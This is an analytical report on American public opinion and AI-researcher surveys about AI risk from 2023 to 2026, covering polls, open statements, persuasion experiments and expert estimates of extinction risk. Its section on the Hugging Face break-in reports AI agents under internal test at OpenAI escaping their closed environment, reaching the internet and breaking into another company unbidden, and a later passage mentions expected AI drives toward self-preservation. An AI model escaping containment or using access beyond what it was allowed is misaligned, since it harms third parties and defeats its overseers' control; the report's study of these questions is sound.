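Other measures from the first half of the year were just as low. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters in February to name the most important political issue in their own words. The economy came first with 31%, followed by immigration with 17%, and too few people mentioned AI for it to have its own category. In Punchbowl News' spring survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of senior congressional staffers expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterm elections, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be.

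Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes Blue Rose polling in which AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. But an issue can outrank these and still be far from the top. In the Napolitan survey, only 1% of voters named climate as the most important issue.

Some people who call extinction likely but rank it low among their concerns probably don't mean what they say. They may never have thought about the subject before a pollster asked, and saying "likely" commits them to nothing. But a low ranking doesn't prove that they are insincere. Voters can list only two issues, and they may reasonably choose ones that affect them this year or that they think politicians can do something about. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, more than trusted either one.

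The Annenberg surveys also suggest that opinions about AI are fairly settled. The centre interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the United States and 0.66 for how often they used AI. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answers predicted the second perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were no guide. People were therefore about as consistent in their opinion of AI as in their reports of their own behaviour, which would be surprising if they were making up the opinion on the spot. The surveys did not repeat a question about extinction, and answers about that could be much less stable.

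### Signs of change by autumn 2026

The Argument's poll took place before the warnings of late summer, so AI may have become more salient since. YouGov found concern rising quickly in its survey of 18 to 21 September, when 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". A Pew survey of 5,273 adults found that the share of Americans who worry that AI is moving too fast had also grown by mid-October (Park, 2026, *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*). A comparison between organisations would have missed this growth, because 63% of Americans told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*), and AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%. These two figures are not comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while nearly all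 of AP-NORC's picked a speed.

Opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, hardened even before the autumn. Annenberg found that the share of Americans who opposed new ones in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, and the share who strongly opposed them rose from 31% to 44%. More people now objected to something that local officials could approve or block, but the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country did not rise over the same four months.

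Other evidence suggests that the change was limited. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The Politico, CBS, YouGov, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac polls all appeared within about four weeks, while warnings from AI company leaders were in the news, so they cannot show whether the extra worry lasted. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran still led voters' priorities at the end of October. AI could have risen well above 6% without reaching the top three, and the best test would be to ask The Argument's question again. The midterm exit poll is more recent, but it covers only people who voted, not the whole public.

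On this evidence, concern was broad but shallow in early summer and had probably deepened somewhat by autumn, more because of jobs and data centres than extinction. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks opinion could move much faster if people saw serious harm for themselves. He compares AI to abortion. Before the Supreme Court ended *Roe v. Wade*, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. Climate change is a less encouraging comparison for safety advocates. It has worried a large share of Americans for decades, through many floods and fires, yet very few name it as their most important issue.

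## What caused public concern to rise?

Experiments show that warnings about AI can make people more worried, at least immediately afterwards. The evidence for other explanations is mostly timing. American concern jumped over eight months that began just after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT's spread, the expert warnings of 2023 and the news coverage of both all fell within those months, so the polls can't show how much each contributed. Fear for jobs best fits the later rise in concern among young adults. The break-in at the company Hugging Face in July 2026 came too late to cause that rise, though it may have added to concern in the autumn.

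### Using AI

Pew's last survey before the jump took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and its next one came almost eight months later. In between, many people tried a capable AI system for the first time, and the experience may have worried them.

More recent data count against the simplest version of this idea, that people become more negative the more they use AI. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the United States, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. This doesn't show that using AI reassures people, because those who dislike it probably avoid it. But adults under 30 were heavier users than people aged 65 and over (37% against 21%) and were still more negative (47% against 30%), so something other than the amount of use must explain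 why young adults are so negative.

Quinnipiac University reported in March 2026 that AI use had grown while opinion of AI had worsened, but this does not show that one caused the other. Most Americans also do not use AI regularly. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63% had used it and 23% used it regularly.

Using AI also seems to teach people little about it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey in which 5,154 adults judged whether twelve statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average. Daily users got 49% right, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. If ChatGPT did raise concern in 2023, it may have done so mainly because people across the country could see in the news what AI could do, even if they never used ChatGPT themselves.

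### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, about a week earlier. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the request did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

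The letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, when Fortune (2023) reported it on 29 March. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, and the total eventually passed 31,000. The letter raised several fears, including propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs and the loss of control of civilisation.

The companies did not pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought the letter asked for too little and wanted an indefinite halt. Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher in AI ethics (research and advocacy focused on present harms of AI, such as discrimination and surveillance), thought the letter emphasised science fiction over existing problems. The letter's first reference was a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT.

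### The Statement on AI Risk

The second warning, announced on 30 May in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), was a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The hundreds of people who signed it included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton (who had recently left Google) and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta.

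The sentence proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it. According to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers hoped to bring extinction risk into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme. They seem to have had some success with officials. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the subject had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time of Britain's AI safety summit that November.

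Some critics thought the subject was getting too much attention. The editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already posing risks. *Big bang, low bar* replies to critics like these, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

Others suspected the company signatories of self-interest. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz saw a possible link between the campaign and AI executives' calls for regulation. He pointed out that social media companies such as Facebook had asked for regulation and then got a say when politicians wrote the laws. The newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that talk of AI's terrifying power was good marketing for someone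 in the position of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

The charge is plausible for the executives, who could sign a sentence that made no demands without hurting their companies. It is much less plausible for the many professors who signed and had no product to sell, or for Hinton, who said he had left Google to speak freely. Some supporters of the pause letter may also have had commercial motives. The Los Angeles Times noted reports that Musk was backing his own competitor to ChatGPT soon after he signed, and a pause would have given a newcomer time to catch up. None of this settles whether the warnings were true, and an executive who profits from a warning may also believe it.

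### The Statement on Superintelligence

The third statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, asked for much more. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025.

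The coalition was also broader. According to the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), it included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Bengio; Hinton; five Nobel laureates; and several religious leaders. None of the signatories it highlighted headed a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The charge that companies were seeking publicity or favourable rules is therefore hard to apply to this statement, which calls for a ban on what several of them say they are trying to build.

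Supporters of the statement did not agree on exactly what they were asking for. Russell said it called for a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thought its main value was making it widely known that so many people objected, which it could do without proposing a specific policy. The post recorded 32,214 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015.

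With the statement, the institute released a poll in which only 5% of Americans supported the current path of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because the 95% would include people with no opinion and people who want fast development under some regulation.

### Did the statements change public opinion?

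YouGov's extinction question can't show what effect the pause letter had, because YouGov first asked it when the letter was already in the news.

The polls are more informative about the May statement, and they show no sign that it caused a lasting rise in concern. Its press release cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, so fear was already widespread before anyone had read the statement. YouGov's figure slipped from 46% in April to 43% in November, though the statement may have caused a brief rise between those dates.

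The superintelligence statement had no visible effect either. YouGov's figure was 43% four months before the statement and 45% five months after, a difference that could easily be chance. American opinion had already worsened in the first half of 2025, before the statement came out.

News coverage probably matters, since most people hear about such statements through the news, but heavier coverage doesn't always bring more worry. British opinion hardly moved in autumn 2023, despite a week of front-page warnings around the government's summit. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, the share of Americans who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in early 2026 and 76% that summer. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points over the same months, so people can turn against part of the industry without hearing more about AI in general.

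### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments can separate causes that polls cannot. The largest is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three studies run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, mostly American. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short summaries about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. They registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the favorable results afterwards.

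The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. These effects were small, but people had read very little. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the effect was 0.31 points, but after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they had run, it could be due to chance.

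They also tested the complaint by *Nature*'s editors that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In one study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result. In the next, larger study, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could have been chance. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The studies therefore give little evidence that talk of extinction distracts the public, though it could still distract politicians or funders, who did not take part.

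Longer reading seems to have clearer effects. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) questioned 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. After reading, people were more negative about AI's impact on society and less confident in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if the first change was real than if there was no change, and about 37 times more probable for the second. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the change, so a small but consistent change can produce a very large ratio.

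The result for loss of control was inconclusive, even though this was a main theme of the warnings. Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading, which may have hidden a change. The warnings had little or no effect on whether people expected AI to replace human workers. Another 718 people read neutral articles about AI, some of which described it in human terms such as "think". This wording made little difference to their opinions, so the content of a warning probably matters more than its style.

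### The Harvard event

A third study surveyed people before and after they heard, in person, the case that AI could cause human extinction. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

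The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer at all. The effect depended heavily on how much people already knew about the subject:

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
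|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among self-described experts came from just two people. The increase among newcomers is more convincing, because nine of the fifteen raised their estimates and none lowered them.

This audience chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, so they were more interested in the subject than most people. The matched results also leave out half of the roughly 180 who came. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same words. The study had no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to give higher estimates after hearing Soares, who co-wrote the study.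 Kestin and Soares acknowledge both the self-selection and the possible pressure.

All three studies measured opinion soon after people had read or heard the arguments, so they don't show whether the changes lasted a week. They make it plausible that the warnings of 2023 contributed to the jump in concern, but they can't show how much.

### Jobs and distrust of technology companies

Expectations of job losses and concern about AI rose over the same two years, and both rose most among young adults. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper written with two other organisations, argues that near-term harms such as lost work raise public concern more effectively than the risk of extinction does, and that campaigns centred on extinction have not kept the public involved.

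But young adults are not especially worried about the jobs they have now. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 29% of adults under 30 were worried about losing their job or some hours to AI, compared with 44% of those aged 30 to 49. That summer, 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on employment, the highest share of any age group. If jobs explain their concern, they are probably thinking about the careers they hope to have, or about other people's jobs. Pollsters disagree about whether young adults are the most pessimistic about employment. Quinnipiac University found in March that they were, while CBS News (2026) found in May that they were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses.

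Some of the concern may be about technology companies rather than AI itself. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a poll in which 52% of voters called big technology companies a greater threat to the country's future than big government, while 47% said the reverse. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, 35% chose the companies. Two polls seven years apart can't show whether distrust of the companies made people wary of AI or AI made them distrust the companies.

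### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and staff did not notice for several days, according to Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

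Safety advocates had long expected a "warning shot" like this, in which an AI system causes real damage, but not a catastrophe, against its developers' wishes. Much of the industry was more worried about the government's response. Perrigo reports that within days, many companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

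In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Higgins (2026) argued that the alarm was overblown. He said that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly, that the agents had followed a logical path to an outside server, and that reporters had accepted the industry's story about how powerful its products were. He may be right about the coverage, but the incident is still relevant to safety because people are likely to make similar mistakes in restricting more capable systems.

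The break-in can't explain most of the changes in opinion that pollsters recorded in 2026. The news came out in the week after the Annenberg Public Policy Center finished its summer survey on 19 July, so opposition to data centres had already risen. Pew found a high level of concern among young adults even earlier, in June.

After the break-in, answers to Quinnipiac University's question about harm in daily life barely changed, while Pew and YouGov both found concern rising by the autumn on questions about AI's speed and its dangers. This is roughly consistent with the break-in having made AI seem more dangerous without changing people's experience of it at home or at work. But a resignation at an AI company and a series of warnings from industry leaders followed in September, and any of these could have had the same effect.

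A better test would compare people interviewed just before the news with people interviewed just after it. The Rutgers survey ran from 5 July to 1 August, so its interviews took place both before and after the news.

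## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

In the longest-running series of surveys, the typical AI researcher puts the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5%. That figure did not rise in 2023, when public concern jumped. Researchers became more supportive of safety research, but mostly before ChatGPT came out. Some surveys from 2025 and 2026 have more alarming results, but they mostly covered different groups of people or smaller disasters, so they are weak evidence that researchers as a whole have changed their minds.

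### Early surveys

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists by the AI researcher Donald Michie in the early 1970s. One question was about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

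The philosophers Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to take a survey in 2012 and 2013. Two of the groups had attended conferences, including one on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. The survey told respondents to assume that machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

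| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| Everyone | 170 | 31% | 18% |

The overall figure of 18% mostly reflects the conference groups, which supplied two-thirds of the replies. The other two groups together averaged about 7%. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so attendees knew who was asking, and they probably already took AGI seriously if they had travelled to a conference on it.

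Selection bias can also make experts look less worried than they are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, tried to reduce selection bias by writing to every author it could reach who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Its 2022 survey drew 738 replies from authors at two conferences, a response rate of 17%. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal and received 2,778 replies, a rate of 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare these results with those of a similar survey from 2016:

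| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an "extremely good" outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The first two rows come from a question much like Müller and Bostrom's, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. But AI Impacts used a stricter standard for the machines, which had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

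Support for safety research among AI researchers rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, but by only 2 points in the following year. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but a 19-point rise is too large for chance to explain. Pew's measure of public concern was flat until the end of 2022, so researchers became more cautious before the public did.

The 2022 survey ended almost four months before ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 survey took place in October, after the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points. Researchers forecast high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier than before, but they did not become more worried about its effects. Their mean estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who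 gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

Part of that fall may be an artefact of who finished the survey. Only 73% of respondents finished it in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. If less worried people were more likely to quit partway through in 2022, the average for that year is too high. The new venues probably had little effect, because respondents from the original two conferences answered much like everyone else in 2023.

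Surprisingly, researchers came to expect advanced AI much sooner without seeing more danger in it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts thought a deadly global catastrophe caused by AI was about five times as likely if progress was rapid as if it was slow, and forecasters explained that society would have less time to adapt. The findings may differ because AI Impacts told people to assume that advanced AI would eventually exist, so a researcher could expect it sooner without changing their estimate of the risk.

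Opinions may also have shifted while the median stayed at 5%, because people tend to give round numbers. In 2019, a separate team surveyed authors from the same two conferences and found a median of only 2% for an extremely bad outcome, according to Grace and colleagues. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 524 took part. If the 2019 figure is right, researchers became less worried after 2016 and then more worried again by 2022.

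### A median of 5% and a mean of 16%

AI Impacts also asked directly about extinction. In the main version of the question, respondents estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or an equally severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity. Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 people answered this version in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

Both figures can be right. Suppose nine researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean is 16%. If the most worried researcher changes 80% to 20%, the mean falls to about 9% and the median is still 5%. A few researchers giving less extreme answers could therefore explain why, on the question about extremely bad outcomes, the mean fell between 2022 and 2023 while the median stayed the same.

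The median better reflects the typical researcher's view, but it shows little about the spread of opinion. In 2023, 47% of those who answered this question put the risk at 10% or more.

### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the extinction question. The second version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median answer was 10% in both 2022 and 2023, twice the median for the general question. Since the groups were random, the most likely explanation is that naming a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

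The third version added "within the next 100 years" to the general question, and the median answer was 5%, the same as with no time limit.

Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of timing. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. On the question about tasks, researchers who were asked to name the year for a given probability expected machines to reach this level in 17 years, while those who were asked for the probability by a given year expected it in 34.

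Estimates of small probabilities may be especially unreliable. Grace and colleagues describe another study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* (2025) about the surveys that this result has appeared only once, and that a researcher who meant a tiny number would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a reasonable defence of the median, though it doesn't show that people can tell a 5% risk from a 2% one.

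The questions also don't separate extinction from disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the 5% refers to extinction, and that the share may be low. Headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore went beyond what researchers had said.

### Did the questions presuppose the threat?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher expects, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion.

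This objection is fair for the question about good and bad outcomes. A researcher who sees a 20% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance of human extinction if they do, would have to answer 10% even though they put the overall risk at 2%. But the main extinction question mentioned only "future AI advances" and did not ask people to assume anything about them. The same researcher could have answered 2% there, and the median answer was still 5%.

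Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to people's estimates of how likely an extremely bad outcome was, so a skew towards junior researchers would matter less than it seems.

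Critics have also questioned the funding because some of it came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its supporters worry about existential risk. AI Impacts answers that much of the money goes to paying respondents about $50 each, which makes the sample more representative.

A more serious possibility is that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt this. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. Most importantly, the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken part because of strong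 views about existential risk.

This is good evidence that committed safety advocates did not produce the 5%. But some of these people chose an answer that included the example "I can't remember thinking about this", so their estimates may be first impressions. Knowing how to build AI systems also doesn't necessarily help someone predict what the systems will do to society.

AI Impacts argues that the forecasts disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. The surveys support that conclusion well, since thousands of researchers gave the risk a substantial probability. They are much weaker evidence that the true risk is 5%, and AI Impacts does not claim that the forecasts are reliable. The views of the 85% who did not reply in 2023 are also unknown.

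### What researchers worry about most

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had written AI papers. It asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The team analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4% of the people it had invited.

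The team read 3,718 written answers and sorted them into categories, with up to three for each answer. These are some of the results, from *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by Karanam, who did most of the sorting:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
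| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology whose main dangers come from how people use it. They call the 3% figure a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives.

The existential risk figure looks less striking beside the others, because even the most common worry appeared in only about a tenth of the answers. Related worries were also counted separately. The shares for existential risk, alignment and control, disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified safety fears add up to 12%, which is an upper limit because some answers belonged to more than one of these categories.

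The UCL result is also compatible with a median risk of 5%, because a researcher can think AI has a one-in-twenty chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Similarly, many more American voters call extinction likely than put AI among their top two issues. In AI Impacts' own 2023 survey, misinformation ranked first among eleven possible problems, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

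Both surveys therefore suggest that extinction is not the main worry of most AI researchers. The UCL answers don't show how likely researchers thought it was, because the team chose not to ask. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that the numbers hide the uncertainty. But an open question about one worry leaves out researchers' lesser worries.

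### Researchers and the public

The UCL team compared its results with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, while 36% of the public did not expect any.

The researchers and the public largely agreed about harms. The top three for both were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later than the public, so small differences between the groups mean little. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in Britain gave much the same answers as those elsewhere.

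O'Donovan and colleagues cite two other surveys with similar results. In a survey by Bao and others of 2,352 scientists who work on AI, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. In a Pew Research Center study, 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic about AI than the public but also wanted more regulation. Experts seem to differ from the public more because they expect greater benefits than because they see fewer dangers.

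In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority. A researcher could hold both views by thinking that the public is right to be concerned but worries about the wrong things.

Researchers and the public may differ most on the speed of AI development. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Tech Brew (2025) described a later survey, apparently the UCL one, in which four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. In September 2026, 64% of Americans said development was too fast and 8% said it was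 too slow. The size of the gap is uncertain because the public poll asked whether AI is moving too fast, not which pace would be best, and was conducted almost three years after the AI Impacts survey.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think the risks are exaggerated and still want researchers to be concerned about them.

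Field found two clusters of opinion. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people could control and switch off. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The first group knew less about safety research. Of all the experts surveyed, a third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

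Field suggests that teaching researchers the basic concepts would help to communicate the risks. Familiarity could make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, and a single survey can't separate the two effects. The sample was also small. Only 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship programme.

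*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher probabilities from a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts judged 24 kinds of risk. They gave 18 of these at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

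These numbers are not comparable with the 5% from AI Impacts, because a "catastrophe" here was far smaller than extinction. It could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is about what Hurricane Katrina cost. The percentages are also means, not medians. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% threshold.

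National security experts have yet another set of priorities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of American national security leaders conducted between April and July 2026. In it, 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to the country. In the institute's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the lead author says that many respondents had revised their predictions in the previous few months. The survey closed before that summer's cybersecurity incidents, so it doesn't show how respondents reacted to the break-in at Hugging Face.

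### Have researchers changed their minds?

Estimates of existential risk vary enormously between groups. These medians all come from questions about extinction or something close to it:

| Group | Date | What the question covered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same forecasting study | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
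| Authors at leading AI venues | October 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI, at any time | 5% |
| Leaders in work on existential risk and AI safety | February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at the Harvard event, before the talk | March 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI if companies carry on largely unimpeded | 50% |

The figures rise with time, but the groups are too different for this to show a dramatic shift in expert opinion. The 25% comes from 59 people at a meeting for leaders in the field, nearly all of whom had presumably decided that these risks were worth devoting their careers to. Their individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The Harvard audience was self-selected and was not a group of experts. Kestin and Soares also point to changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

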